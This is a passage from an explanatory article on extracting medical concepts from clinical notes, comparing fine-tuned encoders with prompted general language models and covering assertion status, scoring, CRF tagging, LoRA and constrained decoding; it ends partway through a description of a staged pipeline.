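# Zero-shot and fine-tuned models for extracting medical concepts from clinical text

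## What medical concept extraction is

Medical concept extraction is the task of finding clinical facts in free text and recording them as structured data that a computer can count and search. Doctors and nurses record much of what they know about a patient in prose, such as discharge summaries and clinic letters, and a good deal of it never reaches the coded part of the record. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, converted 300,720 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital into tables and obtained ten times as many entries on patients' medical history as the hospital's diagnosis codes held. Hospitals, disease registries and researchers now choose between a model trained for the task on annotated notes and a general large language model given only written instructions.

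An invented note shows what the task involves:

> Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. BMI 37. Hgb 7.9, given 2 units PRBC. Metformin 500 mg BID continued.

MI is myocardial infarction, or heart attack. BMI is body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Doctors usually set the threshold for obesity at 30. Hgb is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The patient's level of 7.9 grams per decilitre is well below the healthy adult range of roughly 12 to 17. PRBC is packed red blood cells, which the patient received by transfusion. Metformin is a diabetes drug, and BID means twice a day.

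### The layers of the task

A mention, or span, is the exact stretch of text that expresses a concept, located by its character positions. In the example note, "chest pain" occupies characters 8 to 17 and "MI" characters 31 and 32. An extractor also gives each mention a type, and the list of types varies widely between projects. In 2010 the US research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran a public competition on clinical text that asked entrants to extract medical problems, tests and treatments (i2b2, *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation*, 2010). *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) uses 113 categories, because they also express whether a finding concerns the patient and whether the writer affirms, denies or merely suspects it.

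Most projects treat those last distinctions as a separate layer called assertion status, which records whether a mentioned concept is present, absent, uncertain, past, or about someone other than the patient. In the example, the chest pain is absent and the heart attack is the father's, but a plain word search would put both on the patient's problem list.

Giving each mention a single assertion label produces some odd labels. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* includes an example sentence about a man who "denied" chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath and dyspnea on exertion (breathlessness during effort). He denied all four symptoms, but the dyspnea has the label "conditional", presumably because it would arise only on exertion, while the others have the label "absent". The open-source extraction system cTAKES avoids the problem by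 storing several attributes for each mention. According to Apache cTAKES's *Overview of Assertion*, these cover negation, uncertainty, conditionality and the person concerned, plus a "generic" marker for text such as "gave pt a diabetes brochure", which mentions diabetes without attributing it to anyone.

Clinical notes often mention findings that the patient does not have. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, annotated 1,588 notes from several sources. Their training notes from UT Physicians, a Texas medical group, contain 85,457 medical problems and 46,218 links between a problem and a negating word. In their notes from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, the ratio is closer to one link for every five problems. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) uses such proportions to set a ceiling on accuracy, since a system that treats every mention as present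 is right only when the finding really is present. Assuming no problem has more than one negation link, the ceiling for the UT Physicians notes is about 46%.

Storage can lose the distinction even after an extractor has made it correctly. Stinard points out that OMOP, a table layout that many research databases share, leaves negated conditions out of its condition table. A researcher who looks only there cannot tell a patient who denied chest pain from one who was never asked about it. Test sets can also get the distinction wrong. Software generated the reference answers for Stinard's 400 questions and physicians made 54 corrections, but eight answers still treated a family history entry as the patient's disease.

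Linking attaches details to the concept they describe. "500 mg" and "BID" belong to metformin, "2 units" to the red cells, 7.9 to the haemoglobin, and 52 to the father's heart attack, as his age at the time. Hu and colleagues annotated 16 kinds of such modifiers, including separate ones for a drug's strength, dosage, form, route, frequency and duration. Each detail in the example is next to its concept, but in a list of twenty drugs, a linking error can pair a correct dose with the wrong drug, even though both appear in the note.

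Normalisation maps a mention to a code in a standard vocabulary, so that "MI", "heart attack" and "myocardial infarct" all get the same code. ICD-10 is the international classification of diseases that hospitals use for statistics and billing, and ICD-10-CM is its US version. SNOMED CT is a larger vocabulary for clinical records, and UMLS links many vocabularies. Drugs and laboratory tests often have their own vocabularies, such as RxNorm and LOINC in the United States. The right code can depend on the assertion status. For example, a heart attack in the patient's father should get a family-history code, not the code for a heart attack.

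| Mention | Assertion status | Linked detail | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | absent | none | ICD-10-CM R07.9 (chest pain), kept only with the label "absent" |
| MI | someone else (father) | at age 52 | ICD-10-CM Z82.49 (family history of ischaemic heart disease) |
| BMI | present | 37 | ICD-10-CM Z68.37 (BMI 37.0 to 37.9) |
| Hgb | present | 7.9 | LOINC 718-7 (haemoglobin in blood) |
| PRBC | present | 2 units | a procedure code for red-cell transfusion |
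| Metformin | present | 500 mg, BID | RxNorm 6809 (metformin) |

Any doctor would conclude from the note that the patient is obese and anaemic, but the table omits both conditions because neither word appears in the note. To identify them, the extractor has to make a note-level judgement, a conclusion about the patient from the note as a whole. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* describes how teams in the 2008 i2b2 challenge had to make this kind of judgement, classifying obesity and related diseases in discharge summaries as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned.

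*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the relation between a concept and a note as explicit, implicit or unrelated, and gives a BMI of 37 as an example of implicit obesity. Some of its cases require more medical knowledge. One medication list contains calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide with no diagnosis, and the expert annotators judged that it supports kidney failure. Metformin in the example note similarly suggests type 2 diabetes, though less strongly, since doctors also prescribe it for other conditions.

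Whether an extractor should return an implied diagnosis depends on who will use it. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), base a diagnosis code on the provider's statement that the condition exists. A dietitian may document the BMI, but the patient's own provider has to diagnose obesity. For hospital inpatients, coders leave out an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider indicates that it matters. If the provider has treated it, as with the transfusion here, the coder may ask the provider whether to add the diagnosis. It is therefore reasonable to record "anaemia" in a research database, but premature to put it on a bill.

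Uncertain diagnoses raise the same difficulty. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" at discharge, an inpatient coder codes pneumonia as though it were established. An outpatient coder may not do this and codes the symptoms instead.

### Encoders and general models

An encoder is a small BERT-type language model that reads text and outputs labels rather than writing text. A general model is a large language model trained for many tasks but not adapted to the extraction task. It writes its answer, for example as a list of concepts with their labels.

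Fine-tuning updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using annotated examples, which are notes in which people have marked the right answers. The resulting fine-tuned extractor may be an encoder or a model that writes text. In zero-shot use, a model receives instructions but no annotated examples. In few-shot use, the prompt, which is the text the model receives, includes a few annotated examples, and the model's weights stay the same.

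The earliest extraction systems ran on hand-written rules. *The BioScope corpus* describes MedLEE, which encoded clinical documents in structured form, and NegEx, which used text patterns to spot negated terms. Shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same annotated notes, then helped move the field to machine learning. The 2010 i2b2 challenge covered concepts, assertions and relations between them. According to Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, the next major shift came with BERT, which Google released in 2018. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that GPT-3-family models could extract clinical information with few or no examples, although they had not been trained specifically for medicine. By November 2026, the benchmark *Labeling Clinical Notes With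 Large Language Models* covered 46 large models.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score an extractor, people first prepare a reference standard, the human-verified answers for a set of notes. Suppose that these notes contain 100 true mentions, and that the extractor finds 90 of them and adds 20 false ones. Recall is the share of true items found, 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right, 90 out of 110, or 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

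F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower figure, so an extractor cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, had open models repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, reached a mean sensitivity of 0.97 but a positive predictive value of only 0.4. Those averages would give an F1 of about 0.57.

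F1 does not show which kind of error a system makes. An extractor that finds 80 of the 100 mentions and adds 7 false ones also scores 0.86, but it misses twice as many mentions as the extractor above and adds about a third as many false ones.

The method of averaging also affects the score when a task has many categories. Han and colleagues report a micro-average, which pools all the counts and so lets common categories dominate, and a macro-average, which weights each category equally. They could compute the macro-average for only 48 of their categories, because the others had fewer than 20 distinct examples in the test notes. A good overall score can therefore hide poor results on a rare condition or leave that condition out.

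### Exact and relaxed matching

Scoring also needs a rule for near misses. If the reference standard has "chest pain" and the extractor returns "pain", exact matching counts two errors, one missed mention and one false one, because the boundaries differ. In the worked example, if 10 of the 90 correct mentions had slightly wrong boundaries, exact matching would leave 80 correct, 30 false and 20 missed, and F1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.76.

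Relaxed matching accepts partial agreement, but researchers define it differently. Hu and colleagues require the right type and overlapping boundaries. Han and colleagues ignore positions and accept a pair with the same label if one string contains the other. If the correct answer is "chest pain" and the labels match, "pain" passes both tests. "Denies chest" passes only Hu and colleagues' test, because it overlaps with "chest pain" but neither string contains the other.

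The choice between exact and relaxed matching can change how two systems compare. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Japanese encoders that nearly tied under relaxed matching, scoring 0.836 and 0.841. When the strings had to be identical, they scored 0.764 and 0.803. Exact matching also tends to be harder on models that generate their answers as text. Elvas and Carvalho list boundary errors among the recurring faults of large language models in clinical extraction. Hu and colleagues found fewer boundary errors in BERT than in their fine-tuned LLaMA models, even though BERT missed and invented more mentions overall.

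How much a boundary error matters depends on how the extracted text is used. "Severe chest pain" and "chest pain" normalise to the same code, so the difference is harmless in a registry. "Pain" alone omits the site and normalises to a different code.

### What the output is for

Disease registries, the databases that track every patient with a given condition, depend on people reading clinical notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) describes extraction as a costly bottleneck for registries and for screening patients for studies, above all in interstitial lung disease, where staff must interpret the notes to classify each case. Registry staff who check new entries can remove an invented case, but they won't find a missed one, because nobody opens that patient's chart. Missed cases make the registry's rates too low, and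 also bias them if the misses are concentrated in one group, such as patients whose doctors write very short notes.

Cohort selection, or choosing patients for a study, can tolerate many false positives as long as someone reads the charts afterwards. With a positive predictive value of 0.4, staff read five charts to find two suitable patients, which may be acceptable if almost no suitable patients are missed. The same output is harmful when it goes straight into an analysis. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) extracted data from notes for a retrospective study of lymphedema, a chronic swelling, and its treatments. In such a study, a false entry puts a patient in the wrong group and tends to obscure real differences between groups.

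Billing reverses the priorities, because an invented diagnosis becomes a claim for a condition that the record does not support, and the hospital may have to repay the money or answer to auditors. A missed diagnosis costs the hospital revenue and makes its patients look healthier on paper than they are. CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 2025 Guidelines* (2025) state that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires adherence to the coding rules, so US coders may not apply a looser standard.

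When alerts rely on extracted concepts, a missed concept can harm the patient directly. For example, some hospitals warn staff before a scan with iodine-based contrast dye if the patient has poor kidney function and takes metformin. If the extractor misses the metformin, no warning appears. False alerts cause harm more slowly. If a system attributes a father's heart attack to the patient, it will raise unnecessary cardiac warnings, and clinicians who see enough of those start dismissing the real ones.

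## How a fine-tuned extractor works

The standard fine-tuned extractor is an encoder that tags every piece of a note. A short program joins the tagged pieces into mentions, and another model links details to the mentions they belong to. Developers can also fine-tune a generative model to write out the list of mentions instead.

### From text to tags

The encoder's tokeniser splits the note into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In the example note, "pain" is one token, while "Metformin" may become three: "met", "form" and "in". BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 tokens, and that of ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, holds 50,368. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) expect the larger vocabulary to suit the diversity of clinical terms.

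The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the words on both sides. "MI" after "Father had" gets a different vector from "MI" after "admitted with", which helps later steps tell the two apart.

Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer that converts each token's vector into one score per tag. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the first token of a mention, I a later token in the same mention, and O a token outside any mention. Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such tags on the 2010 i2b2 notes in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*. Three types (problem, test and treatment) need seven tags, a B and an I for each type plus O. The correct tags for "Denies chest pain" are O, B-Problem and I-Problem. When two mentions are adjacent, as in "nausea vomiting", a B tag on each keeps them separate.

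A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If s_i(t) is the score of tag t for token i, then

P(token i has tag t) = exp(s_i(t)) / Σ_u exp(s_i(u))

where the sum runs over all the tags u. Here are invented scores for two tokens, with the probabilities in brackets and the other four tags left out for simplicity:

| Token | B-Problem | I-Problem | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest | 2.0 (0.41) | 2.2 (0.50) | 0.5 (0.09) |
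| pain | 1.0 (0.11) | 3.0 (0.82) | 0.5 (0.07) |

Picking the likeliest tag for each token separately gives O, I, I, a mention with an inside and no beginning. A conditional random field (CRF) avoids this by scoring the whole sequence of tags at once:

P(y|x) ∝ exp( Σ_i [ s_i(y_i) + T(y_{i−1}, y_i) ] )

Here x is the text, y is a complete sequence of tags, and T is a learned table with a score for each pair of neighbouring tags. Dividing by the total over all possible sequences turns the result into a probability.

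Suppose T is −5 for O followed by I-Problem and 0 for every other pair, and "Denies" has the tag O. The sequence O, I, I then scores 2.2 + 3.0 − 5 = 0.2, while O, B, I scores 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0. Across the nine possible taggings of "chest pain", the correct one now has a probability of 0.78, and the impossible O, I, I has a probability below 0.01.

Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, placed a CRF on top of an older kind of network, and Han and colleagues placed one on BERT. Training raises the probability of the annotators' sequences. Since annotators never put an I-Treatment straight after a B-Problem, the score for that pair falls. Lample and colleagues' formula still includes invalid sequences in the total, so they become very unlikely but not impossible. A developer can rule them out by setting the entries of T for invalid pairs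 to minus infinity, which makes the exponential zero.

Decoding means finding the best tag sequence. Thirty tokens and seven tags allow more than 10^25 sequences, but T involves only neighbouring tags, so the program can work from left to right and, at each token, keep only the best sequence ending in each tag. For the example note, it returns "chest pain", type problem, characters 8 to 17. Some projects build assertion status into the tags, as in Han and colleagues' 113 categories, which would take 227 tags. Others pass each mention to a separate assertion classifier.

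### Linking details to mentions

Tagging leaves "Metformin", "500 mg" and "BID" as three unconnected mentions. A second model, the linker, decides whether the two mentions in a candidate pair belong together. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhong and Chen, 2020) describes a design in which software inserts markers into the sentence around both mentions. One set of markers would enclose "Metformin" and label it a drug, and another would enclose "500 mg" and label it a strength. A separate encoder reads the marked sentence, and a classifier uses the vectors of the two opening markers to choose a relation or "none".

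The example note has two treatments (the red cells and the metformin) and three details (2 units, 500 mg and BID), which make six possible pairs, three of them true. A note with twenty drugs and three details for each has 1,200 possible pairs, 60 of them true. Zhong and Chen also built a version that processes many pairs in one pass. It ran 8 to 16 times faster and scored about one point lower on F1.

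The linker receives only what the tagger has found. If the tagger misses "Metformin", the linker can't attach the dose and frequency to it. Pathak, Peng and colleagues (2026) call these cascade errors in *Prompt, Plan, Extract*. If a tagger finds 90% of drugs and 90% of doses, and its misses are independent, the linker receives both members of only 81% of the true drug-dose pairs.

On a collection of news and online text, Zhong and Chen's linker reached an F1 of 72.6 when given the correct entities and 64.2 when given the tagger's output. They tried training the linker on the tagger's imperfect output and passing it extra, weaker candidates, but neither change helped significantly. Assertion and normalisation steps that run after the tagger also lose accuracy when the tagger makes mistakes.

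Repetition in clinical documents reduces the harm from missed mentions. A pathology report may give the tumour size in the specimen description, the summary and the final diagnosis, so the extractor only has to find it once for a registry to record it. Pathak and colleagues counted each fact once per report, and their two-step pipeline recovered 97.7% of the facts in 53 lung pathology reports. If a drug appears only once in a clinic letter, a single miss loses it.

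### Fine-tuning the weights

To fine-tune an encoder, developers run it over annotated notes, compare its tag probabilities with the annotators' tags, and adjust the weights slightly to favour the correct tags. Han and colleagues allowed up to 250 passes over their training sentences but stopped early if the score on a held-back set did not improve for 15 passes. An encoder with a few hundred million weights is small enough that updating all of them is practical.

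A generative model trains on prompts paired with correct answers. Han and colleagues' prompts held a sentence, instructions and a list of 109 labels, and each answer listed the entities with their labels. These models often have billions of weights, so developers commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

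W' = W + (α/r)BA

A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The method rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change.

If W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 values. At a rank of 16, A has 16 rows of 4096 values and B has 4096 rows of 16, so each holds 65,536. Training therefore updates 131,072 values, about 0.8% as many as W holds. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count at rank r as r(n_in + n_out) for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix.

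After training, developers can add the correction to W once and store the result, so extraction takes no longer than with the original model. They can instead keep the correction in a separate file, called an adapter. A hospital could then store one base model and swap between adapters for drugs and tumour stage. Hu, Shen and colleagues calculate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 this way takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

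The frozen weights still take up memory during training. QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in 4 bits each instead of 16 and converts them back to 16 bits for each calculation, while the adapters stay at 16 bits throughout. Because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, the 4-bit format spaces its 16 available values so that each represents a similar share of the weights. QLoRA also compresses the scaling constants needed for this conversion, and moves some of the training data structures to ordinary memory when the graphics processor (GPU) runs out. These steps cut the memory for fine-tuning a model of 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48. Han and colleagues used QLoRA, with a rank of 16 and an α of 32, on models of up to 70 billion weights.

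### Pretraining on clinical text

Encoders are first trained on unlabelled text. Pretraining hides some of the tokens and adjusts the encoder's weights until it predicts them well. Given "Metformin 500 … BID", it should predict "mg". Clinical pretraining continues this process on medical articles and patient notes, so the encoder has processed abbreviations such as "Hgb" many times before fine-tuning starts.

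Sounack and colleagues continued ModernBERT's pretraining with 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical articles and 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text. Their model beat earlier biomedical and clinical encoders on four tasks. A version whose final phase used only articles did consistently worse than the one that finished on clinical text.

Recent results are mixed on whether medical models still beat general ones. The clearest evidence that they do comes from German. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) trained encoders on 13.5 gigabytes of medical text, and these beat four existing general and medical models on four of five tasks. The earlier German medical models had older designs or less training data, which may explain part of the margin over them.

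In French, the advantage of medical encoders shrinks on real clinical text. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared eleven encoders on a task from the production system of Doctolib, a health-software company, and all scored between 77.3 and 79.4. A medical encoder came first, but a general French one scored 78.6, ahead of four of the six French medical models. On one public biomedical test, the best medical encoder led the better general one by about six points.

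The English results are just as close. Peng and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.877 for GatorTron, a clinical encoder, and 0.874 for a general BERT of similar size. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion weights, scored 0.896 after fine-tuning, and a version with additional pretraining on more than 100 billion words of clinical text scored 0.898.

Han and colleagues tested two Japanese encoders, and the one pretrained on clinical records had a lower exact-match score than the one pretrained on Wikipedia. They also compared three pairs of medical and general large models, and the scores within each pair differed by less than 0.01 after fine-tuning. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) similarly reports that Google's MedGemma and its general counterpart, Gemma, performed almost equally well at answering questions about patient records.

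A medical model is therefore worth including in a trial, but its name is weak evidence that it will do better than a general model, which probably learns much of what it needs for a particular task from annotated notes.

### Limits of the design

The classification layer has one output per tag, so the label list is fixed at training time. To add medical devices, a hospital must mark the devices in its existing training notes and train the model again. Changing a definition also requires new annotation, even if the labels keep their names. Pathak and colleagues point out that when the College of American Pathologists updates its reporting guidelines, developers can edit the prompt in a prompted system, while a fine-tuned pipeline needs new annotation. A fine-tuned extractor also reproduces its annotators' habits. In Pathak and colleagues' study, annotators often skipped negative findings such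 as pleural invasion "not identified", and the fine-tuned model skipped them too.

Because each token gets only one tag, a standard encoder cannot return overlapping mentions, such as "Currently unemployed" and "unemployed" in an example from Peng and colleagues. It also cannot return a mention with a gap, such as "chest pain" in "chest and back pain". Peng and colleagues' generative models largely overcame these limits, though they sometimes listed the same mention twice.

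Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and Pathak and colleagues' pipeline used 256. He and colleagues' training collection includes notes from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. These notes average about 2,200 words, so an encoder with a 512-token limit has to process an average-length note in at least five pieces. If a drug is in one piece and its new dose in another, the linker cannot connect them. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so most single notes fit in one piece.

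Generative models usually accept longer text, but their output is capped. When Han and colleagues set the cap at 900 tokens, the larger models found only 57% to 59% of the entities in sentences whose output reached it, compared with 91% to 94% in other sentences. The capped sentences also contained more entities, so the cap may not explain the whole gap, but raising it recovered much of the loss.

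Boundary errors persist after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found that these were the most common errors in concept extraction across all their models. For example, a model might extract "severe headache" where the annotators had marked "headache". One of Han and colleagues' fine-tuned models split the Japanese phrase for the superficial dermis, a layer of the skin, into a tissue and a spatial term.

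The 0.78 in the worked example is a probability under the model, and mentions with that score may not be correct 78% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. To calibrate the confidence scores, developers compare them with actual accuracy on annotated notes kept out of training. A common correction is to divide the raw tag scores by a constant before the softmax. If two tags score 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.98, and dividing by 2 lowers that to 0.88. The winning tag stays the same, but a threshold such as "send anything below 0.9 to a person" is then reliable, at least for notes like those used for calibration.

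### Location and repeatability

An encoder can only label text that is in the note, so every mention comes with its character positions. A reviewer who doubts the metformin entry can easily check it at characters 78 to 86. The label may still be wrong, for example if the father's heart attack is recorded as the patient's. A fine-tuned generative model usually returns the text of a mention without its position. If "pain" occurs five times in a note, the output alone does not show which occurrence was extracted. The model may also write a phrase that is not in the note.

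An encoder with fixed weights also gives the same answer each time for the same text, because it involves no random sampling. Different hardware or software can change the last decimal places of a score and occasionally change the answer when two labels score almost equally. Retraining has a larger effect, since it produces new weights even from identical notes. Han and colleagues trained each encoder three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the F1 scores was between 0.001 and 0.005. Two versions trained this way can have almost the same F1 and still disagree about individual patients.

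## How a general model extracts concepts without training examples

A general model gets its list of concepts and their definitions from the prompt. Ordinary software then checks the model's answer, locates each mention in the note and attaches codes.

### From prompt to coded record

This short prompt would suit the example note:

```
Extract every problem, test and treatment from the note.

problem: a symptom, diagnosis or abnormal finding that the note names,
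  even if it says the finding is absent
test: a measurement or investigation
treatment: a drug, blood product or procedure that the patient receives

For each item, give:
text: the exact words of the note
occurrence: 1 for the first place those words appear, 2 for the second, etc.
type: problem, test or treatment
status: present, absent, uncertain, past or other_person
details: linked doses, values, frequencies and ages, in the exact words

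Do not add diagnoses that the note does not name.
Return only a JSON array. If there is nothing to extract, return [].

Note: Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. BMI 37. Hgb 7.9, given
2 units PRBC. Metformin 500 mg BID continued.
```

JSON is a common text format for named fields. The list of fields and their permitted values is the output schema. A correct answer would be:

```
[
 {"text": "chest pain", "occurrence": 1, "type": "problem",
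  "status": "absent", "details": []},
 {"text": "MI", "occurrence": 1, "type": "problem",
  "status": "other_person", "details": ["52"]},
 {"text": "BMI", "occurrence": 1, "type": "test",
  "status": "present", "details": ["37"]},
 {"text": "Hgb", "occurrence": 1, "type": "test",
  "status": "present", "details": ["7.9"]},
 {"text": "PRBC", "occurrence": 1, "type": "treatment",
  "status": "present", "details": ["2 units"]},
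 {"text": "Metformin", "occurrence": 1, "type": "treatment",
  "status": "present", "details": ["500 mg", "BID"]}
]
```

Each definition guards against a likely error. The model might leave out the chest pain if the definitions didn't mention absent findings, or add obesity and anaemia if they didn't exclude diagnoses that the text doesn't name. Instructions can also cause errors. Han and colleagues told their models not to output the Japanese word for "none", presumably to prevent placeholder entries. But annotators had marked that word as a real expression of absence in 56 of the reference answers.

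The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a program then parses the text into records. Some models write a draft or an explanation first, so Han and colleagues took the last complete JSON array in each zero-shot response. If the output stopped partway through, they kept the complete entries. They scored a response as empty if it had no recoverable array, which happened with one model for 92 of 433 sentences. A hospital should log these failures separately, because otherwise they look the same as notes with nothing to report.

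Next, the program checks that every quoted string occurs in the note and finds its position. Asking the model for character positions works badly, because models process tokens and count characters poorly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on discharge summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 found 3% of the reference mentions when the prompt asked for positions, and 55% when it asked for the text and an occurrence number. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival extraction engine, and they used that engine to re-annotate the notes. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but the difference between the two prompts is large.

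A string search that ignores case finds "mi" three times in the example note, in "MI", "BMI" and "Metformin". If "BMI" had come first, a program that took the first match would have marked part of that word as the mention of the father's heart attack. Matching only whole words avoids this error.

A model may also rephrase the text it extracts. In *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (Nghiem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the model returned "skin concern" for a note that says "concern about her skin". The pipeline compares the model's phrase with every run of consecutive words in the source text and picks the most similar one. It measures similarity with embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. On 24 notes, this raised the exact-match F1 of Gemma 3 27B from 0.864 to 0.906. A section of 100 words has 5,050 such runs, which is manageable. However,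 the pipeline always finds a most similar run, so it will also assign a location to an invented symptom unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

The last step is normalisation. Born and colleagues asked three large models, all since superseded, to write SNOMED CT codes from memory, and 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and nearly all the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. Validating the check digit does not catch retired codes or codes from another organisation's extension of the vocabulary, so a program should look up every code in the edition the hospital uses.

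Letting software propose the codes is safer. In Born and colleagues' version, the model extracts only the mentions, a search finds the five SNOMED CT names closest to each, and the model picks one or rejects them all. With this method, two of the three models each produced one invented code and the third produced none. A real code can still be wrong. In an example from *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), a model coded "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with neuropathy" as diabetes in general. The lookup also needs each mention's assertion status.

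### Constrained decoding

Models do not always follow the format instructions in a prompt. All nine of Han and colleagues' models returned labels outside the list of 109, between 47 and 1,486 times each. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes.

As *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains, software first compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the output can reach and the tokens that may follow. At each step, the program sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a simple case: after the opening brace of a JSON object, only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow. If s(a) is the model's score for token a, and the mask m(a) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, then

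P(next token is a) = m(a) exp(s(a)) / Σ_b m(b) exp(s(b))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The mask removes options, and the remaining ones share the probability in proportion to their original scores. Suppose the model has reached the status of "MI", each candidate word is one token, and the scores are as follows:

| Candidate | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
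|---|---|---|---|
| family | 3.0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| present | 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| other_person | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model's most likely answer, "family", has the right meaning but is not on the list of allowed values. When the mask rules it out, "present" becomes the most likely answer, and the output is valid JSON that wrongly records the father's heart attack as the patient's. Naming the allowed values in the prompt, and choosing names a model would tend to use anyway, makes this error less likely.

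According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, but not whether the output will end or be correct. In a preliminary test by Han and colleagues, one model filled its output with blanks up to the token limit for 334 of 433 sentences, because JSON allows any amount of blank space between fields. They then banned optional blanks. A schema can also block the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so they tried letting two such models reason freely and applying the schema only to the final answer. For the other seven models, the schema barely changed accuracy.

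A stricter grammar could limit the text field to strings that occur in the note. That would stop invented quotations, but the model could still quote the wrong words.

### Ways to organise the prompts

A single prompt for the whole note is simple and lets the model weigh the concepts against each other. Separate prompts allow detailed definitions of each concept but require many more calls. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompts for 19 concepts in dental notes. For each concept, the model first judges whether a sentence contains it, then extracts it from the sentences that passed. The program runs up to three prompts per concept and keeps everything that any of them finds. Combining the results can catch more mentions, but it also keeps every prompt's false positives. Three prompts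 that each found 80% of the mentions would together find 99% if their misses were independent, but one model's misses rarely are.

Chuang and colleagues had each model write and revise its own prompts, then used 200 annotated notes to choose among them. The method therefore still needs annotation, even though it involves no training. Adding definitions and examples improved extraction, while feeding errors back into the revision helped only slightly.

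The prompt can include the guidelines that human annotators would follow, which typically define each concept and describe cases that count and cases that do not. *DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) refines such instructions automatically. Eight open-weight models label the same 25 texts, software finds the passages where they disagree, and GPT-5 mini rewrites the instructions to settle the disagreements. After up to five rounds, the average F1 on five non-medical collections was 75.7, compared with 69.3 for GPT-5 mini alone. Agreement between the models also rose and fell with accuracy, so it can help estimate accuracy when there are no annotated answers. It would not reveal an unusual local definition, because all eight models could agree on the ordinary meaning.

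Few-shot prompts often work better when the examples resemble the target text. For "Metformin 500 mg BID continued", a useful example might be "Lisinopril 10 mg daily continued" with its drug, dose and frequency marked. *OEMA* (Tao, Dong and Zhou, 2025) finds such examples without human annotation. The model labels a collection of unlabelled sentences, and a search retrieves the 12 most similar to the target sentence. Similar wording does not guarantee similar concepts, so the model scores the 12 using the broad SNOMED CT categories they contain, and keeps three. Any mistakes in the model's labels for those three end up in the prompt.

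Tao and colleagues reduce those mistakes with self-consistency voting. They run the labelling prompt five times with random token sampling, keep each mention that appears in more than half of the answers, and assign its type by majority vote. The same method could settle assertion status. If all five answers contain "MI", and three attribute it to another person and two to the patient, the program records it as another person's. If only two answers contain "obesity", the program drops it. Voting removes occasional errors, but it keeps any error the model makes every time and drops any true item the model finds only twice.

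Long reports may need a staged workflow. Pathak and colleagues use four steps on lung pathology reports:

1. The mapper splits the report into sections, such as tumour, margins and lymph nodes, and copies their text unchanged.
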